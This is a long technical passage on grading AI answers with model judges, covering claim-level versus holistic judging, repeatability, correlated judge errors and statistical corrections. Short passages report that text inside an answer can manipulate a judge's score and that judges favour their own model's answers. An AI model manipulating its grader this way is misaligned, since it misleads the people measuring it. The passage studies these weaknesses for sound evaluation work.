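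In the talk slides *Measuring Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson (2026) stresses that TVD-MI rewards overlap, not frequent opinions. This is an advantage when one reviewer finds a fatal error that the others missed. GEM might lower that reviewer's score, but TVD-MI only requires the review to be recognisably about the same paper. For the same reason, a review with the wrong verdict can score as well as one with the right verdict.

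The claim-based version, which Xu and colleagues introduced, is more sensitive. It splits the peer answer into claims and asks the critic whether the candidate answer supports each one. It then does the same with claims from answers to other tasks, and subtracts:

score = share of the peer's claims supported − share of unrelated claims supported.

If the Curie answer supports six of a peer's eight claims and one of 20 claims from unrelated answers, it scores 6/8 − 1/20 = 0.70. General statements add little to the score because they tend to support both the peer's claims and the unrelated ones. As with GEM, errors that both answers share still raise the score.

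Its record against manipulation is more convincing than the whole-answer version's, because it also detected most losses of information. The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewarded 20 of the 30 manipulations when it judged answers directly. This supports Robertson and Koyejo's main argument that the question a grader puts to a model can matter more than the choice of model.

However, on five of the seven datasets the comparison text was a reference answer. The other two, both collections of reviews, used peer answers. On those two, the claim-based version passed all 12 tests for lost information, while the whole-answer version failed four. On the student reviews that GEM's designers had used earlier, the claim-based version correlated at 0.47 with human ratings, compared with 0.04 for the whole-answer version and 0.57 for Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge.

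## Claim-by-claim grading compared with one overall judgement

TVD-MI became more sensitive when its critic checked claims instead of whole answers, but that doesn't show that splitting answers helps an ordinary judge. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues for splitting because correct text can hide a single error when a judge reads an answer as a whole. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a related mistake: a checker accepted statements with several parts because it had found evidence for some of them. But claims can lose their context when they are split, and every extra check can introduce another error.

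Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger, but many of them change more than whether the answer is split into claims. The claim-by-claim version often also has more detailed instructions, more calls to the judge or more evidence, and any of these could explain a better score.

### One judge, four sets of instructions

Zhang kept most of these things equal. The judge received a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, and labelled the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Each judgement took one call, and the instructions were about equally detailed in four designs:

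- **Splitting the answer:** the judge lists the answer's claims and checks each one against the reference.
- **Holistic grading:** the judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.
- **Splitting the reference:** the judge lists the reference's claims and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- **Splitting both:** the judge does both kinds of check.

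Suppose the reference says that Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize for discovering radium and polonium, and the answer mentions only radium. If the judge splits the answer into claims, it finds one, which the reference supports. Splitting the reference instead gives two claims, one of which is missing from the answer.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired each question with two answers, giving 400 judgements per dataset. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference, labelled supported. For TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the other answer was false. ASQA contains ambiguous questions whose references cover several readings, and QAMPARI contains questions with several correct answers. For these two datasets, the other answer covered only the first half of the readings or correct answers and counted as partially supported.

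The table gives each design's accuracy, with the average number of tokens per call in brackets. Zhang ran Sonnet 4.6 on only two of the designs.

| Dataset and judge | Splitting the answer | Holistic | Splitting the reference | Splitting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 97.5% (336) | 97.0% (365) | 98.5% (327) | 98.0% (431) |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% (285) | 96.8% (292) | 97.3% (286) | 98.0% (378) |
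| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% (295) | 93.0% (309) | 95.5% (296) | 96.8% (397) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% (354) | 94.5% (382) | – | – |
| **ASQA** | | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% (570) | 85.0% (493) | 97.5% (631) | 90.0% (852) |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% (475) | 72.0% (410) | 93.3% (526) | 80.3% (701) |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% (505) | 69.8% (424) | 86.8% (547) | 75.5% (738) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% (588) | 81.0% (507) | – | – |
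| **QAMPARI** | | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 97.5% (803) | 99.3% (511) | 99.5% (862) | 98.3% (1,258) |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.8% (676) | 99.8% (420) | 99.5% (701) | 98.8% (981) |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3% (599) | 99.3% (423) | 99.8% (689) | 99.3% (896) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% (786) | 99.5% (521) | – | – |

On ASQA, holistic grading was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than splitting the answer, and it used fewer tokens. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than holistic grading, but used 28% to 29% more tokens. Almost all of the difference came from the incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of them as incomplete when it split the answer, 46.5% when it graded holistically and 87% when it split the reference. On QAMPARI, holistic grading was also more accurate than splitting the answer, but it was already so accurate that splitting the reference could hardly improve on it.

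On TruthfulQA, by contrast, splitting the answer into claims was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than holistic grading, although only the differences for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6 are too large to attribute to chance. One question was which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the answer being graded was the right side. Opus 4.6 graded this as unsupported when it split the answer but as partially supported when it graded holistically.

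The ASQA result occurs because a list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer omits. For example, one answer to the question of when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started gave only 28 July 1923, while the reference added that work on the arch began in October 1928. When Opus 4.6 split the answer into claims, it found one true claim and labelled the answer supported. In the other two designs it ran on this example, it identified the second date as missing.

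Mentioning completeness in the instructions didn't solve the problem. In a smaller test on 50 ASQA judgements, Opus 4.6 got 78% right when told to split the answer into claims and consider completeness, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic instructions. Zhang hypothesises that checking claims one at a time helps a judge notice contradictions, which would explain the TruthfulQA result.

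The study may understate how much splitting can help. Zhang's instructions asked for the verdict first and the list of claims afterwards, so a judge that followed this order without reasoning beforehand couldn't have used the list to reach its verdict. Splitting the reference improved accuracy even with the verdict first, so the instructions had some effect. But a grader that lists and checks the claims before deciding, as FActScore does, might do better than the judges in this study.

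### When an omission counts as a mistake

Zhang's labels also give an advantage to judges that split the reference into points. The incomplete ASQA answers lack half of the reference's points by design, and these judges check for almost exactly that kind of omission. Their high accuracy therefore shows that they penalise incomplete answers, which doesn't make them better at judging whether an answer is true.

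Some of the missing points hardly matter. One question asked when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, and the answer correctly gave 6 December 1865. The constructed label was "partially supported" because the reference also covered the amendment's passage in January 1865. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and marked this one "supported". The hand labels differed from the constructed ones in nine cases, all of this kind, and those nine differences reversed the ranking.

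| Correct verdicts out of 60 | Splitting the answer | Holistic | Splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constructed labels** | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| **Zhang's own labels** | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55 | 53 | 52 |

Claim-by-claim grading agreed with the new labels on only one or two more verdicts than holistic grading did. One person assigned the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts, so they aren't enough to establish which design people would generally agree with. But the results do show that the designs' ranking can depend on whether an omission counts as a mistake.

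A second check used 100 answers that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote to ASQA questions. Zhang labelled them all as supported without checking that they were complete. Judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of them, either because this design is too strict or because many of the answers were incomplete. A program also shortened each answer to create an incomplete version, but it left a quarter of them essentially unchanged. Holistic grading still matched the labels more often than splitting the answer did, but the labels are so noisy that this is weak evidence about real answers.

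### Comparison with legal experts

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, compared graders with people instead of constructed labels. Their method, DeCE, grades answers to legal questions and splits both the answer and a reference answer written by attorneys. Its precision P is the share of the answer's statements that the reference supports. Its recall R is the share of the reference's required points that the answer covers. DeCE combines them into F2, which gives recall more weight:

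F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

In an example about medical malpractice in Minnesota, the reference supported four of an answer's six statements, so precision (P) is 0.67. The answer covered three of the four required points, so recall (R) is 0.75. The resulting F2 score is about 0.73.

Legal experts scored 100 answers in the same way, and DeCE's F2 had a correlation of 0.78 with their scores, compared with 0.35 for a holistic judge that gave each answer a mark from 0 to 4. This comparison favours DeCE because the experts had also split their judgements. When experts instead gave each answer a single overall mark, the holistic judge had the higher correlation, at 0.59 against DeCE's 0.46. Both methods ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were given the reference answer, but DeCE used more computation, with four separate prompts instead of one.

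Other results in the study are more useful for judging the effect of splitting text into claims. Yu and colleagues also tested GPTScore and G-Eval, which rated precision and recall separately without splitting, and RAGChecker, which splits both texts. All of them used the same model and references.

| Method | Correlation with experts' precision | Correlation with experts' recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.69 | 0.80 |
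| GPTScore | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| G-Eval | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| RAGChecker | 0.62 | 0.39 |

DeCE gained a great deal on recall, which it measures by splitting the reference, but almost nothing on precision, which it measures by splitting the answer. This fits Zhang's results on ASQA, and here the scores are compared with real expert judgements. RAGChecker's low recall figure suggests that splitting the reference isn't enough. RAGChecker treats every claim in the reference as equally important, while DeCE counts only the points that attorneys marked as required.

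### What carries over without a reference answer

Two of the designs, including the one that did best on ASQA, split the reference answer, so a judge can't use them without one. The other two designs become much less accurate without a reference. Zhang removed the reference from 40 TruthfulQA judgements and repeated them with two judges.

| Design and judge | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
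| Splitting the answer, Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 62.5% |
| Splitting the answer, GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Holistic, Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 55.0% |
| Holistic, GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 70.0% |

Splitting the answer into claims did better than one overall judgement, but by only three verdicts with Opus 4.6 and two with GPT-4.1. The drop may also be larger than it would be in practice, because the instructions still told the judge to compare the answer with a reference, and the prompt had only the word "missing" where the reference would have been. Some judges may have answered "unsupported" for that reason alone, so instructions written for grading without a reference might work better.

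The explanation for the ASQA result probably applies to grading without reference answers. A grader could find omissions by taking a list of points from the question, documents or a peer answer, and checking the answer against it as it would against a split reference. Zhang's study didn't test such lists, so this is an inference from its results. A list taken from a peer answer would also contain the peer's mistakes.

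The judge's task is fairly simple when it has a trustworthy list of claims to check. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), experts validate the assertions that an answer should contain, and three judge models vote on whether the answer states each one. The judges don't need to read the source document, but producing and validating the list is difficult.

### Long texts and weak verifiers

Much of the evidence on grading without a reference concerns fact-checking with searches. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compares checking a text as a whole with splitting it into claims, checking each claim, and combining the scores into one verdict. Both methods used the same verifier, but the split method ran a separate search and check for each claim, so it used more computation and may have had more evidence.

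The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing would give 50%. The last column covers three splitters, including those from FActScore and VeriScore.

| Text | Verifier | Whole text | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2–56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1–76.8% |
| The same claims with earlier sentences added | MiniCheck | 55.5% | 55.6–56.5% |
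| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3–59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers cut into short claims | MiniCheck | 62.9% | 59.8–61.9% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9–67.3% |

Splitting a text into claims tended to help when the verifier was weak or the text was long, and to hurt when a stronger verifier checked a short text. The gains were small, and some were on tasks where the verifier was barely better than guessing.

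Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A be the verifier's accuracy on a whole text and A′ its accuracy on the smaller claims. Let e be the chance that a search for the whole text brings back misleading evidence, and E the combined chance of an error from splitting and from all the separate searches. Splitting then changes accuracy by

A′(1 − E) − A(1 − e).

In an invented example, e = 0.1 and E = 0.2. If splitting raises a weak verifier's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8, the result improves from 0.54 to 0.64. If it raises a strong verifier's accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.95, the result falls from 0.81 to 0.76. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two kinds of error separately, so the formula is a plausible but untested explanation of their results. If it is right, splitting short texts should help today's stronger models even less.

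Some of the harm came from splitting answers into claims badly. When a model reviewed and corrected the FActScore splitter's claims, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy on whole answers. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also found that verifiers don't always do best on the smallest claims, and trained a small model to choose a better claim size for each verifier.

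*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improved accuracy only when each smaller claim came with evidence that matched it. Giving the verifier the same general evidence for every claim did not reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy. A grader that splits an answer but searches only once may therefore get the drawbacks of splitting without the main advantage.

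### Splitting the criteria instead of the answer

A judge can also break the quality judgement into smaller questions about the whole answer, as CheckEval does with checklists. These methods don't need a reference answer, but they don't test whether checking claims separately helps.

*DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had a judge score two answers on several qualities, using a separate call for each. The judge also chose the weight of each quality, and a program calculated the weighted totals. One task asked a model to speak as Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory* without opening with a phrase such as "As Sheldon", but the second answer did so. GPT-4 gave that answer the higher overall score, 9 to 8, but the first answer was ahead on the weighted totals, 8.05 to 7.8, mainly because relevance counted for 25%.

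The paper's headline improvement of up to 39.6% is a relative gain. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 42.4% to 59.1% on a set of 80 questions, with ties left out. Agreement was already 54.5% when GPT-4 explained its reasoning before giving an overall score, so splitting the criteria added less than five points. On a harder set of 319 questions, GPT-4's agreement was 70.8% with a direct score, 75.2% with an explanation and 77.1% with split criteria. Mistral 7B did better on that set with an explanation than with split criteria, at 43.3% against 39.2%. Splitting the criteria improved agreement for several of the models, all from 2023, but it also used about six times as many calls, so the gains can't be credited to splitting alone.

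A newer study found no gain in overall accuracy. In *SESSE*, Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) collected cases in which a judge had picked the worse of two answers, and had the judge turn its mistakes into narrower questions. For each new pair of answers, the judge picks the relevant groups of questions and votes on each question in them. The answer with more votes wins.

| Judge | Holistic accuracy | Accuracy with split criteria | Pairs left out as ties |
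|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

Only the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance. The prompts and the amount of computation both differed, and both differences should have favoured SESSE, which made many more calls and used questions drawn from nearly 2,000 labelled examples. The effect also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.5% on requests that a model should refuse, but fell by about a quarter on harmless requests that look dangerous, because the judge applied safety questions where they weren't relevant.

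Essay marking gives similarly mixed results. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared models' marks with people's, both for whole essays and for separate qualities such as organisation and word choice. On one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o's marks had a rank correlation with people's of 0.44 for whole essays and 0.47 to 0.55 for separate qualities, after the researchers had improved the instructions for marking those qualities. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation was 0.58 for whole essays and 0.49 to 0.55 for separate qualities.

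### What splitting costs

Splitting an answer into claims adds few tokens if the judge does it within one call, and in Zhang's TruthfulQA test it used slightly fewer tokens than holistic grading. It adds more when the answer is a long list, because the judge has to write the list out again. On QAMPARI, splitting the answer used 42% to 61% more tokens than holistic grading, and splitting both texts used more than twice as many. Zhang had no billing or timing records, so these percentages may not match the difference in price or speed.

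Separate calls raise the cost much further. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four smaller ones, which multiplied the time and cost by about the same factor and left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged. Across the DnA-Eval tests, splitting the criteria took 5,375 calls instead of 899 and raised GPT-4's cost from $14.77 to $51.36. SESSE needs about 282 calls per pair of answers when it uses all its questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did just as well with a fifth of the questions, but that would still take dozens of calls.

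Checking claims in batches helps keep costs down. *DEER* (2025) describes a checker that takes claims in batches of 20, costs $0.95 per thousand claims, and is 77.0% accurate on ordinary claims. DeepFact-Eval's checks of research reports cost over a thousand times as much per claim. The tests differed, but the prices suggest that most of the cost lies in finding and reading evidence, not in splitting the text into claims.

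### Reasons to split apart from accuracy

A claim-level grader may be worth using even if it is no more accurate than a holistic judge, because a writer can use its verdicts to see which claims to correct.

Separate scores for coverage and precision can also show a developer what to improve. In Yu and colleagues' study, the holistic judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest average mark, 3.56 out of 4. Under DeCE, Gemini's answers typically covered nearly all the required points, but their precision, the share of statements supported by the reference, was only about 42%. A model trained on legal texts had the highest precision, about 50%, but covered fewer of the required points. These precision figures are probably too low, because DeCE counts a valid legal source as unsupported if it isn't in the reference.

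Lee and colleagues argue that a second person or model can audit one narrow vote without repeating the whole judgement. On pairs where SESSE's votes tied, Gemini 2.5 Flash's holistic judgements were 69.5% accurate, compared with 94.5% on the rest, so ties could help choose which cases a person should review.

Holistic judges can also give reasons for their verdicts. Zhang asked them to list unsupported or missing points, and in the Sydney Harbour Bridge example Opus 4.6 correctly listed the date for the arch. Zhang scored only the verdicts, so it is unclear whether these lists are less reliable than those produced by splitting answers into claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck* also does not establish whether reasons for each claim help human fact-checkers or just give them more to read.

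### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on what the grade should measure and whether a reference answer exists. The last three rows concern grading without one.

| Question | Design to try first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contradict the reference? | Split the answer | Small gains over holistic grading on TruthfulQA |
| Does the answer cover everything in the reference? | Split the reference, counting only points that matter | Large gains on ASQA and in law |
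| Are the facts in a long answer right? | Split the answer and find evidence for each claim | Mixed, with small gains for weak verifiers |
| Does the answer leave anything out? | Make a list of required points, then check the answer against it | An inference from tests with references |
| Which of two answers is better overall? | Holistic grading with an explanation, splitting the criteria if someone needs to see the reasons | Gains with older judges, none overall in the newest test |

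## How repeatable and accurate the scores are

Repeatability, agreement with people and accuracy need separate tests. For example, a verifier that accepts every claim gives the flawed Curie answer 100% on every run. Its score is perfectly repeatable, and it agrees with a careful human checker on six of the seven claims, but it can't detect an error. A team can test repeatability by grading the same answers again, and agreement by comparing the verifier's verdicts with human verdicts on the same claims. Accuracy is the hardest to test because it requires labels established from good evidence, and people's first verdicts, like those of the DeepFact specialists, may not be good enough.

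### Repeating the same judgement

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge the same texts three times with the same instructions. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for good agreement. When judging whether a summary was consistent with its article, Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.33 and Qwen3-32B had 0.79. When picking the better of two conversations, Qwen had an alpha of only 0.56 and gave the same verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time.

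Verdicts vary partly because models choose words with some randomness. Turning the randomness off makes the verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen's balanced accuracy was 79.4% in a single run, 79.2% without randomness and 80.6% with a majority vote over three runs.

Averaging helps more when the judge gives marks. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 mark four answers to each question from 1 to 10. The best answer got the highest mark 71.7% of the time with one mark per answer and 81.5% with the average of eight. A tie for first place counted as a mistake, and ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5% of questions, so much of the gain probably came from breaking ties. Averaging three marks per answer was enough to get most of the gain.

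Random differences between runs matter most when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, computed its automatic scores, including one for factual correctness, ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but neighbouring models in the ranking were often about that far apart. A claim-level grader's scores can also vary because the splitter produces a different list of claims or the search engine returns different pages, so a fair test of repeatability repeats the splitting and searching as well as the grading.

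### Agreement with people

Raw percentages make agreement look better than it is. Suppose people find 90% of claims true, and a verifier accepts 90% of them at random. The two will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A verifier that agrees with people on 85% of these claims, when 82% agreement is expected by chance, has a kappa of (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is poor.

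Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the difference, accounts for only part of it. If chance agreement is one third, as the paper assumes, 84.9% corresponds to a kappa of 0.77. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them, which probably accounts for much of the rest.

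People also disagree with one another. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's MT-bench data, human judges agreed 82.7% of the time, with an alpha of 0.48. An automated judge that agrees only moderately with one person may therefore do about as well as another person would.

### Why agreement between judges can mislead

Agreement among several judges is strong evidence for a claim only if the judges tend to make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair.

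Kohli converted the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

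Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct label and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be defensible. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of judging model, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Judges that learned the same misconception will confirm it, just as peer answers that share an error will.

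### How a verifier's errors change the total

Even if a verifier's mistakes are random, they don't cancel out when a grader adds up the verdicts. Let p be an answer's true precision, meaning the share of its claims that are really true. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of false claims that it accepts. On average, the grader will report

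observed precision = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. That false positive rate is realistic, judging by the results on FaStFact-Bench.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| From true claims accepted | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 |
| From false claims accepted | 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040 | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120 |
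| Observed precision | 0.895 | 0.785 |

The verifier's errors shrink the gap between the two models from 20 points to 11. Model A's score is almost right because the few true claims the verifier rejects nearly balance the few false claims it accepts. Model B makes more false claims, so the verifier accepts more of them, which raises Model B's score by 8.5 points.

The measured gap between the models is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.55 here. This difference is Youden's J, which TVD-MI also calculates from a critic's decisions. At 0.55, a team needs roughly three times as many questions to detect a difference between the models as it would with a perfect verifier.

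The better model still scores higher on average if the verifier's error rates are the same for both models, but the ranking can reverse if they differ. Suppose model A's true precision is 0.75 and model B's is 0.70, but B's false claims sound more plausible, so the verifier accepts 60% of them and only 40% of A's. A then scores 0.81 and B scores 0.85. Grading more answers would make this wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

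Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09), but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). It judged whole answers, but the formula applies to claims in the same way.

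### Which biases remain in current judges

Error rates can differ between models because a judge favours its own model's answers. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, and all eight showed this preference. Revealing the names reduced the preference slightly, by 0.09 positions, so hiding them does not solve the problem.

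Because every judge ranked the same answers, differences in quality can't explain the result. But the study compares judges with one another, not with doctors, so it doesn't show whose ranking was better. A judge may prefer its own model's answer because the style is familiar or because both draw on the same learned information. If they share information, the judge would also tend to accept the model's factual mistakes.

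*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a weak judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the error. To show self-preference, researchers have to check whether the judge chooses a similarly capable model's wrong answers less often than its own. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were slightly more lenient towards models from their own family, but this did not substantially change how the models compared. Asking narrower questions doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study that found self-preference even when judges graded against a rubric.

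The preference for longer answers seems to have shrunk. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that the correlation between a judge's choice and the difference in length never exceeded 0.011. They used one set of instructions and one set of questions, so the bias could return in other settings. A low correlation with length also doesn't mean that judges detect padding or exaggeration, which often raised the scores they gave in the independent test of TVD-MI.

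Some judges still favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. Norman and colleagues measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from 2025. Qwen was also one of the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, because it repeated the same biased choices. A verifier that reads one claim at a time doesn't have this bias, although the order of the evidence might affect it.

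Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that someone can deliberately manipulate a judge's score with text inside an answer. No defence they tested was best overall, and stronger judges were not consistently harder to manipulate.

### Claims from one answer are not independent

Twenty claims from one answer provide less evidence about a model's accuracy than twenty claims from twenty answers. If a model confuses Marie Curie with her daughter, it may get the dates, the prize and the husband wrong. The verifier's mistakes can cluster too, because one misleading page can affect several verdicts.

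*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on claims from the same answer. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 claims each and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 2,000 claims are worth about 417 independent ones. If the observed precision is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points. Treating the claims as independent would give 1.8. Longer answers would help little, because with this correlation 100 answers can never be worth more than 500 independent claims.

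The effect is often this large in practice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and found that they were equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, so its published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one reading test and 1.10 times as large on another. Because the size of the correction varies between tests, it has to be estimated from the data.

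A team can avoid estimating ρ by using a cluster bootstrap, which resamples questions instead of claims:

1. From a test of 100 questions, draw 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some questions will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, keep all the claims from every model's answer, together with their verdicts.
3. Calculate each model's score and the difference between the models.
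4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% interval.

Comparing models question by question makes the difference between their scores less noisy, because hard questions tend to lower every model's score. If two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were independent.

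If several questions come from the same document, the team should resample whole documents. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its analysis overlooked shared sources, even though its 250 factual statements came from 125 records, two from each. For TVD-MI, the team should resample tasks, because each answer appears in many pairs.

None of this corrects the verifier's errors. In the example with models A and B, a bootstrap would put an interval around 0.785, although B's true precision is 0.70.

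### Correcting the score with a few human labels

If a team knows the verifier's error rates, it can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed precision − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For model B, this gives (0.785 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.70. The team can estimate both rates by having people label some claims that the verifier has also judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty from those labels in the final interval. In one of its examples, the judge accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An interval narrower than 10 points required about 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited answers for the judge to grade.

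The correction is risky when J is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimated rates. It also fails when a team estimates the rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Gemma was actually ahead but appeared to trail by 12.7 points, and correcting both models with the same rates widened that apparent deficit to 33.0 points.

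Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average without estimating the two error rates. People label a random sample of the claims, and the estimate is

human average on the sample + λ × (verifier's average on all claims − verifier's average on the sample).

The last part adjusts for a sample that happened to be easier or harder than the rest. The number λ, usually between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the verifier gets. The original method sets λ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, chooses the value that gives the most precise estimate.

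Suppose model B's 100 answers contain 2,000 claims, and the verifier accepts 78.5% of them. People check 200 claims chosen at random and find 132 true, or 66%. The verifier accepted 153 of the same 200, or 76.5%. With λ = 1, the estimated share of true claims is 0.66 + (0.785 − 0.765) = 0.68. The method raises the human figure by two percentage points because the verifier accepted a slightly smaller share of the sample than of all 2,000 claims.

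With the error rates in this example, the best λ is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 0.67. The verifier's verdicts explain about 38% of the variation in the human labels. If the claims were independent, combining the 200 human labels with the verdicts would give an estimate about as precise as one from 300 human labels alone.

How they spread the checked claims across answers also matters. With ρ = 0.2, checking two claims from each of 100 answers gives about as much information as checking 167 independent claims, while checking 20 claims from each of ten answers gives only as much as checking 42.

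Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, extend the idea to several cheap signals at once. These can include a judge's score, the model's stated confidence and the amount of disagreement between different judge instructions. Their method, LACE, estimates accuracy separately for groups of questions, such as each level of difficulty:

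estimate for a group = human average − Σ βₖ × (signal k's average on the labelled items − its average on all items).

LACE learns the weights βₖ from the labelled items, and they can differ between groups. For example, a judge might be informative on easy questions but useless on hard ones, where its weight would shrink towards zero. If a signal is always too high, the same excess appears in both averages and cancels out.

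Zhang and colleagues show that the labels become worth

1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²)

times as much, where π is the share of items with labels and R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the signals explain. For model B, π is 0.1 and R² is 0.38, which gives about 1.5. They report gains of 2.7 to 11 times on eight benchmarks. By this formula, an 11-fold gain requires signals that explain more than 90% of the variation, so a team with an ordinary verifier should expect much less.

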